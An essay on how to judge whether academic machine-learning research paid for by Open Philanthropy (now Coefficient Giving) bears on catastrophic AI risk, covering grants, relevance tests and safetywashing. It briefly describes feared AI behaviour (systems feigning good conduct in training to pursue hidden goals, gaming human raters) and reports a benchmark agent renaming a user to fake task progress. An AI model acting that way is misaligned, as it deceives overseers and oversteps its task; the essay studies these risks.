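# Assessing the safety relevance of research produced by funded academic machine-learning labs

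## Why funders pay machine-learning professors to work on AI safety

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI) uses it. Since the mid-2010s, philanthropic funders have paid university professors in this field to study how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and how people could prevent one. Much of what these professors publish looks like other machine-learning research, such as methods that make models harder to fool, tests for bias, and new sets of tasks for comparing models. Some of it may bear on catastrophe, but it is often hard to tell which work does from the papers alone.

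Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Open Philanthropy, which has funded many of these professors, has described two ways this could happen. People with bad intentions could misuse a powerful system, or developers could lose control of a system designed to act on its own.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, a call that closed in January 2022, describes how humans could lose control of AI systems. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote it, warned that their account might not represent the whole organisation. Suppose developers train a very capable system by having people rate its behaviour and rewarding whatever earns high ratings. On hard tasks the raters may be unable to tell good work from work that only looks good, and training then rewards work for looking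 good. A system could also acquire a goal that nobody intended and still behave well throughout training, either because no training situation revealed the goal or because the system could predict that good behaviour would lead developers to release it. Beckstead and Bergal feared that if such systems came to do most productive work, humans could lose "most or all influence over the future". Researchers use the term "AI alignment" for the problem of building systems that are more capable than their designers and still try to do what the designers intended.

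None of this was settled when the funding began. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy still called this kind of misalignment speculative and its own reasons for expecting it "plausible (but not conclusive)", but it thought machine-learning researchers could usefully work on the problem.

### The funder and its two aims

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, its staff worked mainly as outsourced grantmakers for Good Ventures. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving because advising other donors had become a core part of its work, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving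 (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion and had worked on AI safety since 2015.

The same announcement makes the case for using charitable money. Leading AI companies benefit quickly from more capable systems, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. Competition therefore gives each company a reason to spend too little on safety.

That argument supports funding safety research in general, and it would apply equally well to a new nonprofit. Open Philanthropy explained why it chose professors in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), its public write-up of a grant to Yoshua Bengio's group and two professors at McGill University. It wanted more high-quality technical research on AI safety and more people "deeply knowledgeable about both machine learning and potential risks from advanced AI".

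Funding a famous lab is an obvious way to draw talented people into safety research. Open Philanthropy understood that many of the most talented machine-learning researchers spent time with Bengio in Montreal before moving to other universities or to companies, and those who became interested in safety there could take that interest with them. It also hoped that respected professors would set an example for a field in which safety research was still new. This aim makes a grant harder to judge later. If a lab publishes four years of forgettable papers but trains one student who goes on to do important safety work elsewhere, the grant may have been well worth the money despite the lab's poor research.

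### How a university research grant works

The funder pays the university, which spends most of the money on doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers (scientists with a recent PhD on short contracts) and occasionally an engineer. The rest covers computing and other costs. The professor already draws a university salary and contributes part of their time.

Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) describes a grant of $1,337,600 from July 2017 to July 2021, or between $320,000 and $350,000 a year, to support Liang and about three graduate students. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the funded research. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a similar grant of $1,450,016 over four years. It supported four graduate students and two professors, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, at roughly 20% of their time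 each. Some grants are much smaller. Open Philanthropy gave Cihang Xie's lab at the University of California, Santa Cruz $114,000 for the salaries and other costs of two students.

The grant was designed to cover about 20% of Liang's research time, so finding little about catastrophe in everything his group published in those years is not evidence about what the grant achieved. Crediting the funder with the group's best safety paper has the same problem, because that paper may have come from the other 80%.

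Professors also had considerable freedom over what to study. Levine and Dragan planned to start with robots whose programmed objective doesn't match what people want, and could change focus during the grant. Bengio could move to any safety project that seemed promising. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most, but chose to leave the research directions fairly open and keep talking with him. This is sensible in a young field, where the funder may well be wrong. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer, had already changed his mind about one line of Liang's work that he had initially doubted. However, this freedom makes the grant write-up a poor guide to what the students eventually did.

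Later grants had stricter terms. In the call that closed in January 2022, Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million for a single project of at most two years and required a three-page progress report every six months. Applicants had to explain how a good result would help avoid the failures that Beckstead and Bergal had described, and the funder promised to examine those explanations critically.

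The grant is rarely the lab's only income. In 2017 Open Philanthropy thought Bengio's institute was already fairly well funded, and gave the amount he said he could use productively. In 2026 Shi Feng of George Washington University had $820,000 from Coefficient Giving and a separate award from Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, to study how AI models learn to mislead their human supervisors, according to the university's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026). Ohio State University's *Event Recap* (2026) records that faculty there also hold awards from both funders. When two funders and a university pay for the same research programme, each can truthfully say that it supported the resulting paper.

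### From chosen professors to open calls

The academic funding went through several stages:

- From 2017, Open Philanthropy made individual grants to professors it had picked out, including Bengio, Liang, Levine and Dragan.
- In 2021 it made a group of grants for research on adversarial robustness, meaning a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail; one of them, in Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021), gave Robin Jia $320,000 over three years.
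- In April 2022 it announced the results of its alignment call, with a total of $14,459,002 in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), a figure that Open Philanthropy revised to $15,700,072 in March 2024.
- In November 2023 Cotra (2023) announced a call for tests of AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks of many steps with tools such as a web browser, and Open Philanthropy closed it in July 2024 after $25 million in grants.
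- In early 2025 it opened a call covering 21 research areas.
- Under the new name, grants to faculty have continued, such as the $412,500 over two years in University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) and the $1 million for a new research group in ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026).

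In 2017 the funder chose a person and left the topic open, but from the 2022 call onwards it more often published the topics and invited applications. This makes the results easier to judge, because the funder wrote down what it wanted before the research began.

The 2025 call is the fullest statement of this kind. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Nonprofits and independent researchers could also apply, but one type of grant was only for academics, a start-up package for a professor opening a new lab. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy grouped the 21 research areas into five clusters.

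| Cluster | Areas | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | Finding inputs that make an AI agent competently pursue behaviour its developers tried to prevent |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | Studying when a model feigns good behaviour in training so as to pursue another goal later |
| Model transparency | 7 | Monitoring a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
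| Trust from first principles | 2 | Estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare for ordinary testing to turn up |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | New research programmes for controlling systems far more capable than people |

Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 research areas as favourites, four of them in the adversarial cluster, and warned that it would hold three others to a high bar. It acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators knew, and did not present it as a ranking by importance. A paper that falls clearly within one of the areas is therefore the kind of work the funder asked for, but it may not help anyone understand or reduce catastrophic risk.

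The call also invited people who had "barely thought about" these topics. Open Philanthropy reported that many researchers had switched into safety in recent years and done good work, and it wanted more to do the same. Such a broad invitation will also attract researchers who want the money but have little interest in switching, and it can be hard to identify them from a short application.

Academic grants are now part of a much larger programme. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. It does not give the share that goes to universities. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation, and is more than a hundred times what Liang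 received in 2017.

### Robustness, fairness and benchmarking research

Three established lines of machine-learning research often come up in arguments about these grants. Each has a large literature, and many people work on it without considering catastrophic risks.

Robustness research is about whether a model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile. The standard example is a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice, which an image classifier then mislabels. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and Open Philanthropy gave Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University $343,235 over three years to study them. A $100,000 gift for research by Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr at Stanford shows why the funder counts this as safety work. Security research on machine learning looks at how a model performs in the worst case, and Open Philanthropy thought this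 a promising way to make sure that models do the right thing generally and not only on familiar inputs. The argument is reasonable, but it is unclear how much a defence for image classifiers can help researchers understand a system with goals of its own.

Fairness research studies whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. StereoSet, for example, measures how often a language model prefers a stereotyped sentence about a group to one that contradicts the stereotype. Funding for catastrophic risk has reached this area at least marginally. The Longterm Wiki lists a $250,000 Open Philanthropy grant for an extra engineer on HELM, a Stanford project led by Liang that tests language models for capabilities, safety and fairness together. A biased model can seriously harm the people it misjudges, but that harm differs in kind from mass death or loss of control, and any claimed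 link between them needs an argument.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,937,000 for a Stanford benchmark that measures the cybersecurity skills of AI agents. It wanted benchmarks like this to give early warning of dangerous abilities. If agents began to succeed at tasks that take a human expert hours, sceptics and people worried about AI might come to agree on how close those abilities were. But developers can also use a benchmark to improve their agents. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its benchmarks might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, but decided that the benefits outweighed this risk.

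So the name of a research area is little help in judging whether the work is relevant to safety. Liang's plan for 2017 included robustness to adversarial attacks and methods for getting a model to recognise what it does not know, and he thought it reasonably likely that the general principles would matter for catastrophic risk. He expected experimentally verifiable progress on the technical problems. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it noted that the effect on catastrophic risk would be "much harder to evaluate".

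## What makes a paper relevant to catastrophic risk

Safety relevance is the degree to which a piece of research helps people understand or reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Most people in the field could accept that definition, but they look for different things when they apply it to an actual paper. At least four tests are in use:

- Topic: the paper falls within an area that someone has listed as safety research.
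- Motive: the researchers wrote it because of catastrophic risk.
- Content: someone has stated a causal path from the paper's result to a lower risk of catastrophe.
- Irreplaceability: nobody else would have published something similar soon afterwards.

A paper can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. A researcher worried about advanced AI can write a paper that does nothing to make it safer, while work meant only to stop vandals from fooling traffic cameras might produce a technique that later helps people control a dangerous system. A result can also be important but earn its authors little credit because other labs were about to publish it.

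The content test comes closest to what a funder of safety research wants to know. Irreplaceability affects how much of the benefit to credit to the paper. The credit due to the grant is a separate question, since a grant may be the only reason one lab wrote a paper that another lab would have published two months later. Topic and motive are useful mainly because they are quicker to check.

### A rule based on motive

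In 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database to help donors compare safety organisations by their research and to give anyone reviewing the field a list to start from. TAI stands for transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it had something substantive to offer on making transformative AI safe and was directly motivated by that problem. They left out papers that researchers would probably have written even without worries about transformative AI.

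Riedel later explained that he meant this topic was unusually likely, compared with others a researcher could pick, to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI. His point had nothing to do with the authors' good intentions.

The rule resembles the irreplaceability test but removes more from the world. Riedel and Deibel imagined that nobody worries about transformative AI, and kept the papers that would then be missing. The irreplaceability test removes only the team that wrote the paper and leaves everyone else as worried as before. If two worried teams work toward the same result, both papers satisfy Riedel and Deibel's rule, but neither is irreplaceable, because the other team would have published anyway.

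Riedel and Deibel judged papers by motive for practical reasons. Neither had the technical expertise to assess how good or important a paper was. Including everything relevant to safety would have given them more papers than they could handle, and Riedel was running the database as a side project. Including only papers that mention transformative AI would have excluded researchers at institutions where colleagues find the subject weird, and they particularly wanted to find and support those researchers. Motive was a compromise, and they admitted that judging it was subjective.

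They also aimed for complete coverage only of 17 organisations with a declared interest in safety, because they could ask those organisations for lists of papers. The 17 did not include Liang's group at Stanford or Bengio's in Montreal.

### Steinhardt's objections

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, welcomed the database but thought its rule treated academics unfairly. He had a stake in the matter as an Open Philanthropy grantee and a co-author of some of the research under discussion.

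Steinhardt began with two 2019 papers on image classifiers by the same first author, Dan Hendrycks. Riedel and Deibel had listed the one with co-authors from DeepMind, Google's AI lab, but missed the other, which had about four times as many citations. Steinhardt thought this kind of bias would hurt junior doctoral students most. Riedel agreed that he and Deibel had no efficient way to find researchers outside the safety organisations. He said that, on reflection, he probably wouldn't include Hendrycks's work at all, because someone would have done it even if nobody worried about transformative AI.

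Steinhardt then turned to verification, which means proving mathematically that a model will behave in a certain way. The database included his verification research with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang, but not the very similar research of Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), one of the missing papers, describes how to train image classifiers with a guarantee against small malicious changes to the image. Riedel added the paper but expected to remove it at the next review because its motivation was too near-term.

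In that case, Steinhardt replied, about half of the DeepMind papers should go too, since they covered almost the same topics and some of them built on Wong and Kolter's method. He thought that most of the listed papers from DeepMind and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety group at Berkeley, would fail a test that excluded papers someone would have written anyway. He accepted that papers like Hendrycks's would probably have appeared within three years, but thought it unreasonable to demand more than that. Riedel said he would drop most of those DeepMind papers. Where the database treated similar papers differently, he preferred to leave them all out.

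Steinhardt's best argument was a thought experiment. If a small team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its concern about advanced AI, had worked on verification and academics had ignored the work, he expected that Riedel would have included the team's papers. In fact, verification became a busy academic field, and Steinhardt credited this to two early papers, Wong and Kolter's and his own with Raghunathan and Liang, which showed other researchers promising approaches. Starting a line of research that many people extend is surely better than starting one that nobody follows, so anyone who would include the MIRI papers but exclude the academic ones has to explain why. Perhaps the MIRI papers don't belong either, or there are two kinds of verification and only MIRI's is relevant, or inclusion in the database depends on something other than impact.

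Riedel excluded the MIRI papers. He added that MIRI's researchers would have explained the connection to transformative AI, which would have either helped a layman like him see the connection or misled him into seeing one that wasn't there.

Steinhardt suggested including early papers that started a productive line of research. Riedel liked the idea but could not apply it, because he couldn't tell from the abstracts of the two verification papers that they were notable. Counting citations would not have been enough, because he would also have needed to know whether safety researchers were citing them. He asked for a rule he could use, but Steinhardt did not yet have one that was quick enough.

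Steinhardt was right that the same work can't be relevant at one institution and irrelevant at another. But his argument doesn't establish that verification reduces catastrophic risk. For that claim, he relied mostly on the fact that MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were interested in it. Neither man pursued the important possibility that there are two kinds of verification and only one is relevant. To settle this, someone would have to read the papers and work out what the proofs could do for a much more capable system.

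Riedel and Deibel's rule also works especially poorly for academic grants. Professors write for conference reviewers, who mostly expect papers to be motivated by present-day uses. A funder could pay a lab to work on catastrophic risk, get the research it hoped for, and find almost nothing in the papers to show why the lab did it.

### A broad list of topics

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks AI research. It needed a definition of safety research that a computer could apply to a very large number of articles, so it left out motive. ETO counts an article as safety research if its main subject is getting AI to do its intended job in real use "with minimal adverse side effects". The centre's analysts tested the definition on articles over several rounds, and ETO then trained a classifier to imitate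 their judgements.

ETO normally counts work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems as safety research. It also counts work that puts a specific conception of fairness into practice, but not debate about what fairness means. ETO calls the definition "broad by design" and warns that people with a narrower idea of safety may have different research in mind. A count of papers under this definition will therefore include a lot of research unrelated to catastrophic risk.

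ETO's collection also leaves out some research relevant to catastrophic risk, so removing the irrelevant papers from it won't produce a complete set. ETO normally excludes research agendas and considers policy research less likely to qualify. It counts only side effects that follow directly from what a deployed system does, so it would exclude a study of how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain governments.

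The definition works well for a credit-scoring model. A reasonable person can infer that the bank doesn't want to discriminate illegally, so illegal discrimination is a failure, and research that prevents it is safety research. But the definition also covers a system that escapes human control, and it gives no way to rank the two failures.

### Tracing a path from result to risk

To apply the content test, a reviewer asks how a result could make a catastrophe less likely. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) has the most detailed set of questions for this. Hendrycks, whose papers Steinhardt had cited, held an Open Philanthropy fellowship at the time. The paper is about existential risk, which Hendrycks and Mazeika define as risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. This is narrower than catastrophic risk, but the questions work for both.

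They start from a rough formula used in safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. A chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), move away from town (less exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In AI, alignment research reduces the hazard by making systems less inclined to do harm. Monitoring reduces exposure because operators notice trouble sooner, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika also include machine learning for cyber defence, partly because thieves might steal a dangerous AI system from a poorly protected computer. ETO normally excludes this research.

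Their questionnaire has 15 questions. The researcher first explains how the work should reduce the risk, which dangers it affects directly, which contributing factors it affects indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Four yes-or-no questions then look for weaknesses:

- Does the result rest on strong assumptions, or lack a demonstration on leading models?
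- Is it implausible that any practical system could ever do the task much better than people?
- Does the method depend heavily on human reliability?
- Does it cost so much in performance or money that companies under competitive pressure would skip it?

Six more questions concern general capabilities, such as reasoning and planning. The researcher has to argue that the work improves safety more than capabilities, and name one way it could speed up the development of dangerous AI. The researcher can express doubts in the last question. No single answer determines whether a paper is relevant.

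Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the questionnaire for a well-known 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues on adversarial training, in which developers attack an image classifier during training so that it learns to resist. They link the paper to lower risk through the familiar worry about training that rewards work for looking good. A capable system will search for behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want, much as an attacker searches for an image that fools a classifier. If adversarial training makes classifiers harder to fool, it may also make the scoring harder to exploit.

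The last step is the weak one because Madry's method protects against changes that are small by a particular mathematical measure of distance between images, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conceded this measure may be irrelevant to a system exploiting its objective. They hoped the general method would carry over once someone found a suitable measure. They also acknowledged that most companies don't use adversarial training for image classification, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive.

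The exercise is useful because it shows a reader which step to doubt. But Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote this answer about other people's work five years later, and an imaginative person could do the same for almost any paper in machine learning. An outsider judging a grant should therefore ask how plausible each step is, not only whether a path exists.

Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against demanding a direct link between a piece of research and a particular failure. They argue that accidents in complex systems usually have many interacting causes, so research can help by making safety features cheaper or by improving the attitudes of the people who build the system. They are right about accidents, but their assessment of a paper on adversarial training lists "safety culture" among the benefits because the paper gave researchers something to measure, and every benchmark does that. A paper should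 get credit for an indirect benefit only if its author can name who would act differently because of the result, and how.

### Four papers compared

Real papers make the tests easier to compare. Wong and Kolter's paper is the example of certified robustness, meaning resistance to attack that comes with a proof. For a given image, they considered every output the network could produce if an attacker changed each pixel by up to a set amount. These outputs form a complicated shape, so they enclosed it in a larger, simpler one. If nothing in the larger shape changes the label, no attack within the limit can succeed. They then trained the network on the worst case in the larger shape. On a standard set of handwritten digits, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range could push the network's error rate above 5.82%. A known attack raised an ordinary network's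 error rate to 81.68%.

*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) proposes a fairness measure of how much worse a model treats some group than the population as a whole, without knowing in advance which groups matter. The measure takes the gap between a group's average error and the overall average, multiplies it by a weight, and finds the largest result over all possible groups. If every group has equal weight, a limited sample can't give a reliable estimate of this number. If smaller groups get smaller weights, a computer can find it quickly by sorting people by their error. On four datasets, including one on reoffending and one on credit, Khani and colleagues halved a closely related measure of unequal error while raising average error by 2–3%.

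*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the interpretability paper, meaning that it studies what happens inside a model. If a prompt contains a few pairs of opposites, a language model will produce the opposite of the next word. Todd and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that carry the information about which task to do. They recorded the average activity of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, while the model read correct examples. They then gave the model examples with scrambled answers, restored the recorded activity one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They added together the recorded activity of the ten most influential heads in a model called GPT-J to get a "function vector" for the task. Inserting such vectors while the model read prompts with no examples raised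 average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, where AI agents browse internal websites, write code and message colleagues. The best agent tested completed 30.3% of the tasks, though agents have improved greatly since.

| Paper | Topic | Motive | Content | Irreplaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
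| Wong and Kolter | Yes | Not stated | Possible, with one doubtful step | Doubtful |
| Khani and colleagues | Yes for ETO, no for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Not stated | Weak | Unclear |
| Todd and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Stated in one sentence | Doubtful |
| Xu and colleagues | Doubtful for ETO, yes for Open Philanthropy's 2023 call | Not stated | Plausible, but with a cost | Unclear |

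The topic test is the easiest to pass, and its result depends on whose list one uses. The fairness paper qualifies under ETO's list, which includes unwanted bias, but it fits none of the five clusters in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. The agent benchmark fits Open Philanthropy's 2023 request for tests of agents. It does not fit ETO's list, because ETO looks for work on making systems behave as intended, and Xu and colleagues mainly measured how much the agents could do.

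Three of the four papers give no sign that catastrophic risk motivated the work. In their certified robustness paper, Wong and Kolter referred to the "high-stakes nature" of many machine-learning systems. Khani and colleagues mentioned banking and criminal justice in their fairness paper, and Xu and colleagues mentioned companies adopting AI and its effect on jobs in their benchmark paper. Todd and colleagues presented their interpretability paper as a study of how models learn from examples, but wrote in an ethics note that they intended it to make models easier to audit, understand and control. The funding doesn't follow this pattern. The fairness, interpretability and benchmark papers all acknowledge Open Philanthropy, while the certified robustness paper credits DARPA, the US military's research agency. The papers alone don't show whether the stated motives are a poor guide to why the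 work exists, or whether Open Philanthropy paid for research that its grantees would have described in the same way for any other funder.

Judged by content, certified robustness has the same path to relevance that Hendrycks and Mazeika described for adversarial training, including the doubtful step about distance. A proven defence has an advantage over one that has only survived the attacks tried so far. But Wong and Kolter's method needed too much computation for large images, and they pointed out that real attackers aren't limited to small changes in pixels. Other researchers had already fooled face-recognition software with specially made glasses.

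The fairness paper could also be linked to catastrophic risk, but its guarantee doesn't constrain error in rare situations, which matter most for catastrophe. Khani and colleagues showed that their measure limits how much worse a model can do if the population shifts towards one group, and a catastrophe might well begin with a model meeting unfamiliar conditions. The guaranteed limit on a group's gap is the measure divided by the group's weight. Suppose the measure is 0.1, a value they use as an illustration, and the weight is the square root of the group's share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of the population then has a weight of 0.1 and a limit of 1. Error in their setting runs from 0 to 1, so the limit has no effect for this group or any smaller one.

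Todd and colleagues' work connects to catastrophic risk more directly. If auditors could identify the task a model is carrying out internally, they might catch it doing something other than what its users asked. The experiments are still far from this because they used tasks like naming capitals and translating single words. Todd and colleagues also warned that people could use the same knowledge to insert harmful functions into a model.

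The argument for the benchmark comes from the funder, not Xu and colleagues. Open Philanthropy wanted early warning of dangerous abilities, and a score for office work could contribute to that. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an agent that couldn't find the right colleague to ask also renamed another user to match. That failure is closer to what safety researchers worry about than the score is. But the benchmark may also advance capabilities. Xu and colleagues suspected that models were better at programming than at office work partly because developers had concentrated on well-known coding benchmarks. If so, a good benchmark for office work will help developers build better office agents, which would count against it under Hendrycks and Mazeika's questions about general capabilities.

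Irreplaceability is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, but simultaneous discovery provides some evidence. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) appeared about two months after Wong and Kolter's paper, and Wong and Kolter called it "concurrent work". The later paper covered only simple two-layer networks, and its guarantee on the handwritten digits was much weaker, at 35% error. The field would have had some certified defence by early 2018 without Wong and Kolter, but perhaps not one as good. Todd and colleagues likewise reported that another team had independently found a "cousin" of function vectors, using different models and tasks.

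For the benchmark, the evidence weakly suggests the opposite, that no one else would have made it. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes a later benchmark whose creators chose to build on TheAgentCompany because it was closer to real applications than the alternatives. TheAgentCompany also took 20 people about 3,000 hours to create, which would discourage casual imitation. But several other teams were building agent benchmarks at the time, and one of them might have made something similar a year later. The fairness paper is even harder to judge, because many groups were working on related measures but none had produced this one. Finding no similar work is only weak evidence that no one else would have done it, because researchers often abandon a project once someone else has published it.

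## Relabelling and safetywashing

Suppose a lab takes money for safety research and publishes a paper on training image classifiers to resist altered photographs. There are at least four explanations, and one of them is innocent:

- Relabelling: the lab would have written the paper anyway, and described it in the funder's terms to win the grant.
- Safetywashing: the lab presents its classifier as a safety advance, but the classifier copes better with altered photographs only because it is larger and better at everything.
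- Drift: the lab agreed to study how AI systems exploit flaws in their objectives, then moved to image classifiers because results came faster there.
- Dual purpose: the method protects today's classifiers and would also help people control a much more capable system.

The complaints about relabelling, safetywashing and drift are different, though it is easy to call all three safetywashing. Relabelled research can be highly relevant to catastrophic risk, and the only problem is that the funder paid for work it would have got for free. Safetywashed research may exist only because of the grant. Drift can be an improvement, and Open Philanthropy's early grants allowed it.

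The categories also overlap, since some research serves both safety and another purpose. This work is the easiest to relabel, because the lab has a reason to do it apart from safety and can still describe its safety purpose honestly. So a truthful account of why a paper matters for safety is no evidence that the grant changed the lab's research.

### The argument that grants buy new labels

People who are suspicious of academic grants mostly worry about relabelling. In the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post arguing that the field should move into universities, a commenter named Steven was happy for donors to fund particular professors for particular projects. But he suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), the university would spend the money on "whatever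 their professors would have been doing anyway" and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, likewise thought that researchers have a reason to describe their work as safety to please grantmakers, even when it mainly advances capabilities.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Universities reward professors for publishing.
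2. "Safety" is broad enough to cover much of what professors already publish.
3. Research money is interchangeable, so a lab can rearrange its other funds around a safety grant.
4. The funder cannot easily check what its money changed.
5. So the grants mostly buy new labels.

The usual worry is that the need to publish pulls researchers towards small problems. In the same discussion, a commenter named Simon argued that academics concentrate on what they can do with current systems and on subproblems that don't take long, and so never face the core difficulties. The post's author thought the field needed the pressure to publish, because to get a paper past reviewers, a researcher has to turn a vague worry about advanced AI into a defined problem with a result that other people can check. The author suspected that a shortage of such problems was keeping excellent researchers away, and accepted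 that academics would sometimes chase the wrong measure, but preferred that to a field "unable to measure much progress".

This is a good objection, since pressure to publish doesn't in itself favour old topics. The objection holds only if the concrete problem keeps whatever made the vague one worrying. Another commenter, Lukas, warned about problems that are "too watered down compared to the real thing" and mislead people into thinking alignment is easier than it is. Certified robustness may be an example, because a limit on changes to pixels is easy to prove theorems about but may have little to do with the systems people fear.

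The second premise is plainly true of the term "AI safety", which is used broadly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that includes any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, Critch explains that he made his research agenda explicitly about existential risk, and calls "AI safety" a "glomarization", meaning a way of neither confirming nor denying what one is talking about.

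The forum discussion contains a small example of how a broader label can change an assessment of academic research. One commenter said that people outside universities had made most of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model. The reply was that academics had made most of the important advances in interpretability generally, such as SHAP and LIME, which count only if the word "mechanistic" is dropped. These methods estimate which features of an input most affected a model's output, and companies use them to explain ordinary predictions such as credit decisions.

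However, although the breadth of the word "safety" makes relabelling possible, a new label is sometimes correct. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for familiar risks with predetermined triggers. Just five dealt with failures that machine-learning researchers had documented well but safety testers had mostly ignored. One such failure is distribution shift, in which a model does badly on data unlike its training data. Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to recognise these problems as safety concerns. If they are right, a robustness professor who starts calling the work safety research is alerting safety researchers to a problem they have missed.

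A lab's grants can be interchangeable. For example, a lab might have $300,000 from a government agency, which pays for three students working on image classifiers, and then win another $300,000 for safety research. If the terms allow it, the professor can move the three students onto the safety grant and hire three more with the government's money. Papers on image classifiers will then list the safety funder in their acknowledgements, but the safety grant's real effect is whatever the three new students do.

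That might be more image classification, or safety research that the professor had long wanted to try. So if money is interchangeable, the papers that acknowledge a grant are a poor guide to its effect, but it doesn't follow that the grant had no effect. Money is also less interchangeable in a lab with two students and one grant, which has little to rearrange. Steven's contrast between a project and an endowed chair matters here too, because a funder can judge a proposed project on its merits and compare it with projects outside universities. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants, which paid for people and left the topic fairly open, fall between the two. The argument rests on an assumption about how far money changes what scientists study, which is an empirical question.

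Open Philanthropy has had ways to check the work it funds, such as the progress reports it required in its 2022 call. These checks are better at catching false claims and drift from the proposed research than at catching relabelling. To detect relabelling, the funder needs to know what the lab would have done without the grant, which a progress report doesn't show. The best evidence the funder could easily get is the lab's earlier papers, which show whether the professor was already working on the topic.

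The argument is therefore most convincing for a large, loosely defined grant to a rich lab that already publishes on topics the funder counts as safety. It is least convincing for a small project on a topic the funder specified, run by someone new to the field. It also assumes that the purpose of the grants was to produce papers, but Open Philanthropy partly wanted to draw talented people into safety research.

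### From companies to benchmarks

The word "safetywashing" began as a complaint about companies. Adam Scholl proposed it in *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. He modelled it on "greenwashing", in which a company misleadingly presents itself as kind to the environment. He expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to exaggerate how much their projects helped. His example was a new company that wanted to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence", though he admitted he knew only what was on its website. One reader remembered hearing the word among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl was probably not the first to use it.

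In the comments, Hendrycks recommended the questionnaire he wrote with Mazeika. One reader feared that such forms would push researchers to claim safety benefits their work didn't have. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that researchers were already telling funders their papers were relevant, and that a written answer would at least give critics something specific to attack. The colleague suggested requiring the form only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or whose authors want safety funding. The form seems useful against false claims, but it would do little against relabelling, because a lab can fill it in honestly for work it had already planned.

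Unlike a company's carbon emissions, AI safety has no agreed measure, so an accusation of safetywashing may amount to a disagreement about which research is worthwhile.

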